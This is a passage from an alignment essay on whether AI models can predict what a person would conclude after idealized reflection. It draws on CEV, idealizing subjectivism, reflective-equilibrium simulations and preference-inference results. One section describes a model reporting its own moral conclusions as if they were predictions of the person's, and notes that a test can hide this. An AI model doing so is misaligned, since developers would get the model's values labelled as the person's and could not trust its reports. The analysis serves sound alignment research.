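Mathematics has an advantage over moral deliberation, though. You can check a proof without being clever enough to have found it, because each step has to follow from earlier ones, and a computer can often do the checking. Mistakes get through, such as a plus sign that should have been a minus, but another mathematician can find the faulty line and show it to everyone.

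Suppose a model predicts that Fred would be a vegetarian after ten years of moral philosophy, but an error in its reasoning has reversed the conclusion. We could check whether its facts about animals are right and whether its argument is valid. But Ann and Bill accepted the same facts and the same valid argument, which meant they couldn't go on believing both that eating dogs is wrong and that eating pigs is fine. Checking the argument could not have predicted that Ann would give up one belief and Bill the other.

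As with Steve, asking today's Fred doesn't settle the matter. The model could explain its reasoning to him over several months, and he might come to agree. But he might also have accepted the opposite conclusion if the model had argued for that.

Inventiveness is also less useful without a reliable check. In mathematics, a system can try a thousand ideas and discard the 999 that fail. A system that produces a thousand plausible stories about Fred's moral development has no similar way to find the right one, and a more inventive system would only have more stories to choose from.

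### The model's conclusion or Fred's

A comment on the LessWrong forum post *alignment do what i would have wanted you to do* divides the task of building an AI that acts on idealized deliberation into three parts: describing the process, making its outcome the AI's only goal, and making the AI able to approximate the process well enough. AI models' new mathematical results bear on the third part because they show that models can complete long, difficult reasoning. But the process is supposed to be Fred's deliberation, and a model that reasons well may carry out its own deliberation instead.

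People often substitute their own judgment for a prediction of someone else's. A parent who tells a child "you'll thank me when you're older" may have predicted how the child will develop, or may just have decided what is best and assumed that any sensible adult would agree. A model could do the same without intending to mislead. When a developer asks it what Fred would conclude after careful thought, an obvious strategy is to think carefully about the question and report its own answer.

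Suppose Fred promised his dying mother he would never sell the family farm, and he now needs the money. The model considers what philosophers have written about promises to the dead and concludes that Fred may sell. Fred might read the same philosophy, make no mistakes, and conclude that he has to keep the farm. The developer wanted Fred's conclusion, *R*(Fred, *q*, *I*), but got the model's, *R*(model, *q*, *I*).

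The substitution does no harm on questions where everyone who goes through *I* reaches the same answer. It can also be hard to notice. Suppose a test has 100 yes-or-no questions, 80 of this kind and 20 whose answers depend on the person. A model that always reports its own well-reasoned conclusion gets the 80 right. If Fred agrees with it on half of the other 20, it scores 90%, even though it does no better than chance on the questions where Fred's character matters.

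Soares warned against a related error, which is to point a superintelligence at a language model's picture of human beings and tell it to pursue whatever those simulated humans would find worthwhile. He thought this would probably turn out much worse than pointing it at a careful human, because small flaws in the model's picture of how people reflect would compound into large differences in what they end up wanting. He also suspected that minds that start out with slightly different drives can end up far apart after reflection. If so, it isn't much comfort that a model's values look close to Fred's today.

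The most optimistic answer is that good minds converge. The AI safety researcher davidad defends it in a *Dialogue* about whether good is a *natural abstraction*, roughly a concept that very different minds would all arrive at by studying the same world. He argues that language models have recently grasped what it means to be good "rather than merely mirroring human values", and places the change somewhere between GPT-4 and Opus 4.5, a later Anthropic model. He thinks the view he held until 2012, that an AI superhuman in every cognitive domain would also be superhuman at morality, explains this change much more easily than the view he held from 2016 to 2023.

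If davidad is right, a model's own moral conclusions could be very valuable. But they would predict Fred's well only if reflection also leads Fred to the good, which is a further claim about Fred. The evidence is also ambiguous, because a model that had only learned what kind of moral reasoning thoughtful people admire would make much the same impression on them as one that had understood what is good.

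All of this assumes that Fred has a reflective view for a model to get wrong. But when Byrnes distinguished the two senses of "human values" in his comment, he added in parentheses that he wasn't sure the second was a coherent definition of anything.

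## The view that there may be no single answer to predict

Philosophers have argued for more than a century about whether an idealized version of a person could settle what is good for that person, and many of their worries apply directly to *R*(*p*, *q*, *I*).

*Idealizing subjectivism* is the view that something is valuable for you if, and because, you would value it after some process of idealization. Someone who believes in moral truths that don't depend on us could agree that a perfectly informed person would value kindness, but would say that this is because the person had noticed that kindness is good. For an idealizing subjectivist, the person's response makes kindness good, relative to that person.

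The view is attractive because it lets people be wrong about what they want without assuming that values exist independently of people. But it depends heavily on *R*. If it is true and *R*(Fred, *q*, *I*) has no single value, then there is no single answer for an AI to miss. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has described idealizing subjectivism as roughly his best guess about the nature of value, and has also detailed his concerns about it.

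### Mistaken beliefs and divided minds

In one of Carlsmith's cases, Alfred wants his new puppy, Doggo, to be happy. But Doggo is a simple robot that feels nothing, and Alfred would stop caring about its happiness if he knew. This is like the case of Fred's boxes, because Alfred's aims would stay the same and he is only wrong about what would serve them.

Most of Carlsmith's other cases don't work this way.

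| Person | Situation | What idealization has to settle |
|---|---|---|
| Betty | She is passionate about a cause, but only because she wants to impress a friend | Whether a feeling's origin discredits it |
| Denny | He knows that $10,000 would save several lives but is inclined to buy a grand piano. He would donate if he pictured the lives vividly | Whether to trust the vivid state or the ordinary one |
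| Giovanni | He thinks he must ruin a suit to save a drowning child, may buy a suit instead of saving a distant child, and sees no moral difference between the two | Which of the three beliefs to drop |
| Harriet | She wants a co-worker to suffer and wishes she didn't | Which of the two desires wins |

Carlsmith stipulates that Giovanni would decide there is a moral difference after all. Someone else with the same three beliefs might stop buying suits. Both must give up one of the beliefs to be consistent, but logic doesn't determine which one.

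These cases would be easier if people were like Clippy, a paperclip maximizer whose goal is written in a known place in its software. You could make Clippy much better informed and then check that the goal hadn't changed. Carlsmith thinks people have no such place, only a mix of desires, habits and beliefs. The idealization procedure has to turn this mix into something definite, and we can't check the result against the person's real values because, on this view, their real values are whatever the procedure produces. So an AI whose learned world model represented Fred perfectly might contain only his desires, habits and beliefs, and no definite set of values.

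### Choosing the procedure

Full information is the most natural idealization to start with, but someone who knew every fact would still have to decide, for example, how much to trust a simple moral theory when it conflicts with common sense. Philosophers have proposed adding vivid imagination, calm reflection, or long arguments and votes among copies of the person. Carlsmith asks why we should trust the judgments people make when calm more than those they make when emotional, and knowing all the facts wouldn't answer that question.

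Full information is also a strange condition, because no human brain could hold it. Carlsmith imagines galaxy Joe, a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy. Galaxy Joe wants to create patterns of light that bounce between tiny mirrors. Galaxy Joe says this is a bit like happiness, though probably not conscious, and that creating a world of happy puppies instead would be a terrible mistake. By hypothesis, Carlsmith would agree if he went through the process that produced galaxy Joe. But he can't tell now whether galaxy Joe has found something precious or gone badly wrong. Similarly, if a dog's mind were enlarged until it knew everything, it would be odd to ask the resulting being whether to have the dog put down.

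A much smaller change can raise the same doubt. Suppose a novel regularly turns altruists into egoists. It contains no falsehoods or logical errors, and you learn that it would have this effect on you. After reading it, you would say it had opened your eyes, but your friends would say it had brainwashed you, and today you might agree with them. An AI could predict your reaction perfectly and still be unable to determine whether *I* should include the novel.

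One possible test is whether the persuasion would have worked whatever its content. If an orator could convince you of anything, his convincing you of something means little. But the test would also count against your love of your hometown, since you would have loved a different one if you had grown up there, and few people regard that love as a trick. The test would also let through harmful messages that work only because of their content, as some might.

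Perhaps people should choose their own procedures for reflection. If we go by their present attitudes, they may be as conflicted about how to reflect as they are about everything else, and trivial circumstances might change their choice. This approach also rules out criticizing their present choice, though some people would choose to stop learning early and keep their current beliefs forever.

If we go by people's idealized attitudes instead, we have to choose an idealization, and how to choose one was the original question. It is like asking a group to use the best voting system to pick a voting system. Requiring people to endorse the procedure after going through it doesn't help much, because a procedure that brainwashed them into maximizing paperclips could also leave them grateful for it. Yudkowsky avoids the circularity by having programmers supply an initial procedure, but the result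 may then depend on which procedure they choose.

It is also hard to say where idealization should stop. Suppose the answer is whatever ten copies of you would conclude after a thousand years, with another ten copies checking each step. Carlsmith asks why it shouldn't be a hundred copies, or a billion years.

Carlsmith ends up treating idealized selves as advisers. A friend of his was upset that his own ideal self might be like Voldemort, the Harry Potter villain. Carlsmith answers that the friend is free to reject that self. On this view, *R*(Fred, *q*, *I*) gives the opinion of someone Fred could become, and Fred still has to decide how much that opinion matters.

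### Why a subjectivist would idealize at all

In 2005 the philosopher David Enoch asked what reason subjectivists have to idealize people's desires. If you want to know the time, it makes sense to put a fresh battery in your watch, because the time doesn't depend on what the watch shows. If the time were whatever the watch showed, a new battery wouldn't make the watch more accurate. Subjectivists think that desires make things good, so it isn't clear why they should want to improve the desires first. Enoch suspected that they do it to avoid implausible results, a reason that doesn't come from their own theory.

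Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, replied with the example of testing which ice cream you like best. A careful tester would cleanse your palate between flavors, change the order, and make sure the first spoonful didn't taste of toothpaste. These precautions give you an accurate idea of what each flavor is like, and the tester can take them without knowing your favorite in advance or believing that you ought to have a particular one. Information about a possible life likewise gives you an accurate idea of what that life would be like. If you long to marry your high school sweetheart but the two of you would be miserable together, the marriage you want isn't one you could have.

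Enoch wasn't persuaded and replied in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*. Jurjako, in *Normative Reasons*, argues that at least some theories of this type can justify idealizing, for instance by openly revising what we ordinarily mean by "reasons". Enoch had already conceded that his challenge does much less damage to theories that do this.

Sobel's reply is convincing for Alfred, who has a false picture of Doggo. It may also apply to Denny, if he doesn't fully understand what it means to save a life. But it gives no reason to remove Harriet's malice, since she may know exactly what her co-worker's suffering would be like and want it anyway. In CEV's terms, the reply justifies asking what we would want if we "knew more", but not what we would want if we "were more the people we wished we were".

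Even a perfect idea of every option may be impossible, because some experiences change the person comparing them, so their order matters. Sobel had earlier pointed out that nobody could compare all of their possible first kisses by experiencing them, because after the first one they would no longer be someone who had never kissed anybody.

### Too many ideal selves

More information can rule out options. Someone about to drink a glass of petrol, thinking it is gin, would stop if they knew. But information also adds options, because a person who has never heard of kiwi fruit might love it. When the options are whole lives, information can add more than it removes.

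One philosopher imagines a woman called Greenie, who wants health, friends and interesting work, and very much wants to protect the environment. Her ideal selves include a marine biologist, a climate scientist, an investor in green technology and perhaps a contented eco-terrorist. The terrorist despises the others for their comfortable lives, and they are horrified by the terrorist. But all of them are fully informed and consistent, so none can point to a factual or logical mistake by another.

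We could pick the ideal self most like the present Greenie, but it isn't clear how to measure likeness, or why the present Greenie should be the standard when her mistakes were the reason for idealizing. The ideal selves could vote, but somebody would have to choose the voting rule, and Greenie might see no reason to obey the winner. The philosopher who invented her prefers to let the present Greenie survey all her ideal selves and choose which one to trust. That gives an answer if she would reliably choose the same one, but then someone who is still confused and badly informed makes the decision in the last step of *I*.

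Computer models suggest that several endpoints are possible even when the rules of reflection are completely explicit. Philosophers often describe moral reflection as a search for *reflective equilibrium*, in which you adjust your judgments about particular cases and your general principles until they fit together. Freivogel (2023), in *Does reflective equilibrium help us converge?*, simulated this process using a score for each combination of judgments and principles:

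*Z* = 0.55*A* + 0.35*S* + 0.10*F*

*A* measures how well the principles account for the judgments, *S* how much the principles explain with how few assumptions, and *F* how close the judgments remain to the original ones. In one example, a person starts with three judgments:

- A judge must not frame an innocent person to save five hostages.
- A bystander may divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one worker instead of five.
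- A bystander must not push a man off a bridge to stop the trolley.

The principle that you must let five people die if saving them requires killing one fits the first and third judgments but forbids diverting the trolley. With the weights above, the simulated person adopts the principle and gives up the second judgment. Somebody else might keep the judgment and look for a different principle. The weights are therefore part of *I*. Freivogel chose these weights because they helped the simulations reach a full equilibrium, which doesn't tell us how a real person would balance the three aims.

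Sometimes two adjustments score equally well and the process branches, so one starting point can lead to different equilibria. Freivogel ran the model on thousands of randomly generated sets of arguments and found that reflection increased agreement but did not produce unique results. The arguments had no actual content and the simulated people never talked to each other, so the results don't establish how often a real person's reflection has several endpoints. A 2013 comment on LessWrong, *A couple of quick points about "reflective equilibrium"*, raises the possibility that some people have no endpoint, because their conclusions keep changing as they revisit the same arguments.

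### Disagreements that reflection may not remove

CEV also needs some agreement between people. In *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*, Baumgaertner and Lassiter (2023) built a model in which every person is guaranteed to reach an equilibrium. They still found it surprisingly difficult to get a community to settle on a small number of equilibria.

In *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024) reject CEV partly because they don't expect such agreement. They think CEV treats moral disagreement as the result of misunderstanding, too little time to think, or impulses that our best selves would reject. They discuss a story by Yudkowsky in which religious fundamentalists who are about to finish a superintelligence imagine how they would feel if an atheist were building it. The fundamentalists and the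 atheist come to accept each other's arguments for not imposing their own morality on everyone. Leibo and colleagues think real societies contain disagreements that argument can't resolve, and that courts, legislatures and habits of compromise let people live together anyway.

A 2025 follow-up, *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome quilt*, objects to the assumption that rational people with enough time, information and freedom from bias would eventually agree. It calls this assumption the "Axiom of Rational Convergence" and compares it to Euclid's axiom about parallel lines, which mathematicians can replace without contradiction to get a different geometry. It also says that convergence should be studied empirically, and that many disagreements seem to survive more education and more time to think.

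That evidence comes from the reflection people have actually done, which is far shorter than the reflection CEV calls for. CEV also has a clause for cases where the extrapolation diverges, so it doesn't require people to agree about everything. People could also disagree permanently even if each of them has a single reflective view. A Christian who believes in the soul and a Buddhist who denies it might both keep their beliefs through any amount of study, which would make both easy to predict.

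Leibo and colleagues also point out that communities differ in which arguments they accept, which matters more for a single person. Many communities distrust any conclusion that depends on a long chain of hypotheticals, partly because such chains leave room for self-serving reasoning. If Fred reflects by those standards, he may reject an argument that he would have accepted by the standards of a philosophy seminar, and the phrase "thought better" doesn't specify which standards to use.

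### Nina's three books

Some questions may still have an answer. Carlsmith doubts that many of his ideal selves would devote their lives to eating bricks or producing helium. If all the plausible ones reject brick-eating, then devoting his life to it would be a mistake for him, whatever else they disagree about. Similarly, the word "bald" clearly applies to some people, even though nobody can say exactly how few hairs it takes.

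There are also general reasons to expect some agreement between procedures. *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) points out that extrapolation requires accuracy and competence, and argues that almost any set of goals needs these, along with honesty and predictable rules. But it admits that honesty isn't guaranteed, since an idealized humanity might approve of some well-meant deception.

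Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) makes a more hopeful comparison when discussing how likely a very good future is. Very few ways of shaping metal produce a flying machine, yet aircraft are common because designers aimed for flight. A narrow target can be easy to hit if people steer towards it. But designers can check whether an aircraft flies, while on the subjectivist view a person who reflects has no independent target to check against.

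One person can face both stable and unstable questions, as an invented example shows. Nina is a doctor in a refugee camp, and her mother, who lives alone in another country, is becoming frail. Nina is going to read three books: a philosopher's argument that distance makes no difference to what we owe people, a novel about a daughter who comes home too late, and a memoir by an aid worker whose employer replaced her within a week.

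| Order of reading | Should Nina go home to her mother? | May she secretly give her mother's savings to the camp? |
|---|---|---|
| Argument, novel, memoir | No, she should stay | No |
| Novel, memoir, argument | Yes | No |
| Memoir, argument, novel | Yes, but she should send half her salary to the camp | No |

If Nina starts with the argument, she treats the novel's effect on her as a bias to resist. If she starts with the novel, she is so sure she belongs at home that she assumes the argument must contain an error. If she starts with the memoir, she decides that the camp doesn't need her, and the argument then convinces her that it does need her money. The order doesn't change her answer about the savings, because she would distrust any argument for stealing from her mother. In all three cases she has read the same books, so knowing everything in them doesn't settle what she should do.

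A predictor could report that Nina would never take the savings, and that whether she would go home depends on what she reads first. That answer is correct and useful, and it describes the spread of her extrapolated wish. Percentages are harder to interpret. A prediction that there is a 70% chance Nina would go home requires some rule for how much each order of reading counts, and the phrase "on reflection" doesn't supply one.

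### Missing ground truth and missing facts

Suppose that under *I*, Nina reads the novel, then the memoir, then the argument, over three quiet weeks, but she never actually does this. There is still a fact about what she would have concluded, or at least about how likely each conclusion was. Nobody has observed that fact, so ground truth is missing, but a better model of Nina could get closer to it.

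If *I* specifies only that Nina reads the three books, there may be no single fact about whether she would go home. A better model of Nina wouldn't help, because the question is incomplete. Somebody would have to specify the reading order or accept a range of answers.

These two situations can look the same to a developer, who in both cases has a prediction and nothing to compare it with. The model's confidence doesn't distinguish them either. The model might predict "go home" every time because it always simulates the same order of reading, or because its output reflects a judgment that Nina ought to go home.

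Experiments could help, but Nina can read each book for the first time only once, so researchers would need to assign many people at random to different reading orders. If the groups finished with different views, the order would matter for at least some people. If the groups finished with the same average view, that would be weaker evidence that the order didn't matter, because the same order could push some people towards going home and others away from it.

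The researchers could then give everyone more time, let them reread the books, and have them talk to people who had read the books in a different order. If the differences between the groups shrank, this would suggest that people had been converging on the same answer and had stopped too early. If the differences lasted or grew, it would be more likely that no single answer existed. Either result would be only weak evidence about what fifty years of reflection would do.

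A simulation could restart Nina any number of times, but any disagreement among the simulated Ninas might come from the model, as might their agreement if the model tends toward one answer. Researchers would first have to show that the order of reading affects the simulation as it affects real people.

With an experiment of this kind, researchers could establish exactly whom the novel that turns altruists into egoists changes and how long the change lasts, but not whether *I* should include the novel. Someone who believes in an independent moral truth could then ask whether the readers had moved towards it or away from it, while an idealizing subjectivist could only consult more versions of the reader, some who have read the novel and some who haven't.

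## What text and ratings could teach a model about reflection

If a developer specified *I* completely, down to the order of Nina's books, the question would be definite. But a model could predict Nina's answer only if its training had taught it something relevant. Most of its training data is text people wrote and ratings they gave, and both reflect what those people thought at the time.

### Why text teaches present intent

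Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, gives a simple account of where text comes from. A person has beliefs about the world and desires about how it should be. Together these produce an intention to communicate something, and the intention produces the text. The probability of a text is then a sum over everything that could have led to it:

*P*(text) = Σ *P*(text | intention) × *P*(intention | beliefs, desires) × *P*(beliefs, desires)

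A language model sees only the texts, not the writers' purposes, but estimating those purposes helps it predict what comes next. Suppose half the reviews of a kettle are written to recommend it and half to warn others. Of the first group, 90% end by saying the reviewer would buy it again, as do 10% of the second. A model that ignores the reviewer's purpose can only give that ending a 50% chance. Its average penalty, measured by the negative base-2 logarithm of the probability it gave to what came next, is 1 bit. A model that has inferred the purpose from the opening sentences averages 0.47 bits. Pre-training adjusts the network to reduce this penalty, so it rewards inferring what the writer wants.

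Andreas tested the idea on an invented encyclopedia. A third of its authors believed one set of statements, a third believed another set, and the rest believed both sets, including the contradictions. He trained a small network on 10,000 articles without author labels. After five statements of a new article, a simple readout of the network's internal state identified the type of author with 98% accuracy. When he set the internal state to the average for the first type, the network produced that type's statements 89% of the time.

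Andreas also describes an experiment on real text, in which Radford and colleagues trained a network on 82 million Amazon reviews without their star ratings. A single unit in the network tracked whether a review was favorable, with 92% accuracy. These were small networks, and Andreas acknowledges that his account leaves out emotion and text written with no particular intention. But it explains well why later models are so good at inferring present intent.

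Fred's reflective view of Steve can't have caused any of his messages, because he wrote them all while he hated Steve and never reached that view. The messages may still be evidence about it. How Fred takes criticism, or whether he has ever admitted to being wrong, affects both what he writes and what he would conclude after years of thought. But training only checks the model's guesses about what he writes, not its guesses about what he would conclude.

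### Two models that training cannot tell apart

Imagine two models, X and Y, that give the same probability to every text anyone has written. A developer asks both whether Fred, who has never thought much about animals, would endorse vegetarianism after going through *I*. Model X puts the chance at 30% and model Y at 80%.

Pre-training scores a model by summing −log *P*(text) over the texts in its data. X and Y get the same total, so this score gives no reason to prefer either. More text wouldn't help if the models also gave it the same probability. Which model a developer ends up with depends on things unrelated to Fred, such as the design of the network or the random numbers it started from.

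A short online post, *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, compares a similar problem to a joke theory of physics in which invisible angels push every particle around exactly as general relativity predicts. No observation could favor general relativity over the angel theory, but this hardly matters because engineers could use either one. It does matter with preferences, because two explanations of the same behavior can imply opposite actions for an AI. One commenter gives the example of someone who drinks coffee and has never tried heroin. Perhaps they would rather not depend on coffee and drinking it is a mistake, or perhaps they really want heroin, since they would be happy and seek more after trying it, and abstaining is the mistake.

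X and Y are an extreme case, and there is a good objection to concluding too much from them. Suppose many people like Fred did go through *I*, wrote about it, and endorsed vegetarianism 80% of the time. Model X would have to predict all of them correctly and then treat Fred as an exception for no reason. We normally reject such needlessly complicated explanations, and networks may well have a similar tendency. So a model might still learn about Fred from other people, but it would need records of people who went through something like *I*, or rules of thought that carry over to people who didn't.

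### Telling preferences from errors of reasoning

But preferring simple explanations doesn't always work. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, consider an observer trying to infer a person's values from their behavior. They model the person as a reward function and a planner. The *reward function*, *R*, gives a value to each action in each situation. (It is unrelated to the *R* of *R*(*p*, *q*, *I*).) The *planner* is everything that turns *R* into a *policy*, including the person's biases and mistakes. A policy specifies what the person does in every situation.

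Their first theorem is that for any policy and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that policy. The one-line proof is to choose a planner that ignores its input and always produces the policy. So behavior alone can't rule out any reward function. For example, someone who eats cake every evening may love cake, or may hate it and be very bad at avoiding it.

The theorem allows absurd planners, and a preference for simplicity does not rule them all out. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it, and they find that three absurd explanations are among the simplest.

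| What the person wants | How the person chooses |
|---|---|
| Nothing | They would act this way whatever they wanted |
| Exactly what they do at each moment | They always take the best option |
| The opposite of everything they do | They always take the worst option |

Running a complete explanation's planner on its reward function recovers the policy, so no such explanation can be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy. Each explanation in the table adds only a few lines to that program, so it is about as short as possible.

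A sensible explanation of people's choices has to contain more than the policy that predicts them. For example, seeing an irrelevant number changes what people will pay for things, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. To separate what people want from this bias, the explanation must record the size of the distortion in each case, but no part of the policy is labeled as a distortion. Even if you found the sensible explanation, you could reverse every value and every choice rule in it to get another that is about as simple and predicts the same behavior, but in which the person wants the opposite.

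Program length depends on the programming language, so the result holds only for languages that can express these operations briefly. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture, but do not prove, that sensible explanations are longer. Their reasons are that people disagree about what is rational, even with their former selves, and that centuries of work on human rationality have produced no simple recipe. The problem is still standard in the field. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls inferring rewards from behavior ill-posed, because many reward functions fit the same observations.

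This result concerns a different gap from the one between X and Y. Armstrong and Mindermann's observer already knows what the person would do in every situation. That includes what Fred would say after ten years of moral philosophy, so the observer would know *R*(Fred, *q*, *I*) for any fully specified *I*. But it still wouldn't know whether Fred's conclusion expressed his values or came from mistakes he made along the way. So if *I* includes a phrase like "without errors of reasoning", no amount of observation can determine what that phrase requires.

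### What extra assumptions can do

People constantly judge one another's preferences and mistakes, and their judgments often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions they didn't get from observation alone. They call these *normative assumptions* because the assumptions concern what is reasonable to want or choose.

A common one is that people choose better options more often, with some random noise:

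*P*(option) ∝ exp(*β* × value of option)

The number *β* sets how reliably a person chooses the option he values more. If *β* is 1 and Fred picks tea over coffee 73% of the time, he values tea about one unit more. This calculation assumes that mistakes are random, so it fails when they are systematic. If a man tries to quit smoking every January but keeps smoking, an observer who treats all errors as noise will conclude that he values cigarettes highly.

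Looking inside the person might help too. In one of Armstrong and Mindermann's examples, a poker player with a full house calls. She may want the money and have calculated that her cards are probably better. Or she may want to flatter her opponent by losing to him, and have guessed from his confident play that he has the one hand that beats hers. If you could read her reasoning as a program, you could see whether she estimated her chances from the cards or from his manner. But you would need to know what each part of the program stood for, and the parts of a brain aren't labeled.

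*Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) proposes starting with tasks where researchers already know what people want. For instance, drivers don't want to hit things, so a model can learn from their steering how wishes turn into actions, then apply that lesson elsewhere. Doing the same for reflective endorsement would require a group of people whose reflective views were known, and developers don't have that ground truth.

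Another approach assumes that the person is still learning. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) consider cases like a film service whose user hasn't yet discovered that they like thrillers. The user's early choices are poor evidence, but the service can use the fact that they improve. What it can learn depends on how they improve:

- If all we know is that the user's average loss from choosing badly shrinks toward zero, the service can learn which option is best. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee learning how much the user values the others.
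- If the user follows the noisy rule above, and their estimates approach the true values fast enough, the service can recover the relative values of all the options by counting how often the user picks each one.

These guarantees are real, but they suit film recommendations better than extrapolated volition. They assume that the user has fixed values to discover, which is doubtful for Nina, and that the service can watch the user learn. In the simplest version of the first case, the successful method is to predict that whatever the user chose last is best. The service therefore never learns what is best before the user does, whereas an AI that acts on Fred's reflective view would have to know that view before Fred does.

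### Records of people who changed their minds

Training text contains a lot about reflection, including memoirs about leaving a religion and letters about a revenge the writer regrets. This is probably enough for short extrapolations. Thousands of people have described sending an angry message at night and wishing by morning that they hadn't, so a model can warn Fred that he may regret sending his.

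Some records even mark the moment a person's view changes. On Change My View, a discussion forum on Reddit, users post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. When a reply changes their view, they award it a "delta". Hoang, Ransom and colleagues (2025), in *A Hybrid Theory and Data-driven Approach to Persuasion Detection*, gave language models a post and two similar replies, only one of which had earned a delta, and asked which was more persuasive. Three models, all old or small by current standards, chose correctly between 57% and 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Accuracy rose to as much as 83% when the models instead rated each reply on qualities such as how interesting it was, and a separate program learned from past deltas how to combine the ratings.

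The task in that test is to identify which argument changed someone's mind. Predicting whether a person will change their mind at all is closer to what an AI would need to know about Fred, and it seems to be harder. Hoang and colleagues report that the researchers who first assembled these posts had trouble predicting which users were open to persuasion. Deltas also miss people who change their minds without admitting it.

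Who writes about a change of mind matters as much as what they write. Suppose 10,000 people think hard about a question and 1,000 of them change their minds. A change of mind makes a better story than keeping the same view, so 600 of those 1,000 write about it, compared with 900 of the other 9,000.

| | Changed their minds | Didn't change | Share who changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone who thought about it | 1,000 | 9,000 | 10% |
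| Everyone who wrote about it | 600 | 900 | 40% |

A model trained on the 1,500 accounts would learn that 40% of people change their minds, which is accurate for the accounts but a poor prediction about people. Anyone who knew that changers were six times as likely to write could correct for it, but the accounts don't contain that number. Even if you knew that 10,000 people had thought about the question, you wouldn't know how many of the 8,500 who wrote nothing had changed their minds. The true share could be anything from 6%, if none of them did, to 91%, if all of them did. Surveys can narrow this range if they question a random sample, as deliberative polls do before and after a discussion.

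Text can be skewed in the same way toward changes of mind in one direction. People who leave a strict religion may write more memoirs than people who quietly join one. Novels add thousands of invented changes of mind, which novelists choose because they make good endings.

Accounts of regret are also hard to interpret, because someone has to decide whether the regret or the original choice was the mistake. If Fred spares Steve and later wishes he had killed him, few people would think the later wish shows better judgment. Their view relies on a normative assumption about hatred, which a model might learn from their writing. Text therefore has an advantage over behavior alone, because it records people's judgments about which choices were mistakes. But the writers might have revised those judgments if they had reflected further.

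Philosophical writing contains most of the arguments that Fred would meet during a long course of study, along with the standard replies. It contains much less about how those arguments affect readers such as Ann and Bill, who drew different conclusions from the same argument. The people who write it also enjoy following an argument to an odd conclusion, and Fred may not.

### Moral change over centuries

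Societies change their moral views too, and historical text records some of these changes from beginning to end. *ProgressGym* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) provides 38 gigabytes of text from 1221 to 2022 and language models that stand in for the people of each of nine centuries. One test has an algorithm learn from the preferences of successive centuries and scores how close its values come to those of later ones. With one training method, an algorithm that extended the trend in preferences scored 29.5, while one that only kept up with them scored 23.3. With another method, the algorithm that kept up scored higher, 31.7 to 30.1. Qiu and colleagues call these results exploratory.

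The historical stand-ins also had a weakness. Qiu and colleagues made them by giving old texts to Llama 3, which had already been trained on modern ones, and found that the stand-ins reflected historical trends only to a limited extent. Some newer models avoid this problem because they are trained only on old text. One of them, Talkie, was trained on 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) published in English before 1930. In principle, researchers could ask such a model where moral opinion was heading and compare its answer with what happened. But archives contain what some people chose to write down and others chose to keep, and Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026), who had people talk to Talkie for *Time Machine Experiments*, warn that its answers don't establish what people in its period believed.

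People's accounts of moral change can even get the direction wrong. Yakura and colleagues note that people consistently describe past generations as kinder and more honest than their own, although repeated surveys show little change in how people rate the morality of their own time.

Even a perfect history of opinion would be a poor record of reflection, because opinion can change without anyone reflecting. Support for a practice could fall from 70% to 20% in sixty years without one person changing their mind, if its supporters died and their grandchildren grew up with different views. When individuals did change their minds, they may have been responding to a new law or a new source of income rather than an argument. A model that correctly forecast the opinions of 2100 would predict what a different set of people will approve of, but not whether people today would agree with them after thinking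 about it.

### Running the process forward

This may seem too much to require of the data. Astronomers can predict an eclipse a century from now because they learned the laws of motion from past observations, measured where the Moon is today, and calculated forward. Similarly, if a model learned how people reason, it could start with Fred as he is now and simulate taking him through *I*, even though neither Fred nor anyone else has ever gone through it.

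Learning such rules can help a language model predict text. Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023), in *Conditioning Predictive Models*, point out that if you describe a researcher starting a project and ask for the results a year later, a good predictor has to estimate what the researcher did and thought in between. Predicting how a novel continues after skipping ten years of a character's life requires a similar estimate. This is the best argument that training on text could teach a model about reflection, because it doesn't depend on the text recording anyone's reflective view. The argument also gives a reason to choose between X and Y, if only one of them applies the same rules to Fred as to everyone else.

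As in astronomy, a forecast for new conditions works only if the same laws hold there and the forecaster knows the starting state well enough. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) examines the second requirement and finds that an agent's behavior only partly reveals its picture of the world. A careful forecast of what the agent would do in new conditions may therefore have to be a set of possible actions.

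Researchers have started to check whether models get the laws right over short periods. In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 try to change people's minds about claims such as "Social media are making people stupid." The participants reported how much they agreed after each message. About half barely changed their ratings. The others shifted a lot early and then moved partway back, so a measure that captured only the peak, as a delta might, would overstate the lasting change.

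Moore and colleagues then replaced the participants with language models told to play people with given starting beliefs. Another model read the conversations and scored how human the belief changes looked, from 0 to 100. Real people scored 80.0 and ordinary simulated participants 64.7. The simulated participants' beliefs also changed more when the persuader just repeated that the claim was true or false than when GPT-5 made arguments. In one case, repetition moved a simulated participant's belief from 3 to 92 out of 100, while GPT-5's arguments left it at 3.

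A different kind of simulation scored much higher, at 81.3. It kept an explicit network of related beliefs, updated it after each argument, and used a language model only to read the arguments and write the replies. Researchers had chosen the rules for updating beliefs, so the improvement came from an added assumption about how people think, not from more text.

In a small pilot comparison, all the simulations predicted particular people's final beliefs about equally well, and about as well as a prediction based on another person who had started with similar beliefs. An ordinary simulated participant may therefore reach roughly the right beliefs after four messages through the wrong process. That might be acceptable over so short an exchange, but over a simulated decade, a Fred who gives in to repetition could end up believing whatever claim he heard most often. Moore and colleagues ran the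 language models without step-by-step reasoning. Newer models that reason may do better, but they would need to be accurate over far longer periods than anyone has tested.

### Asking for a text that nobody can write yet

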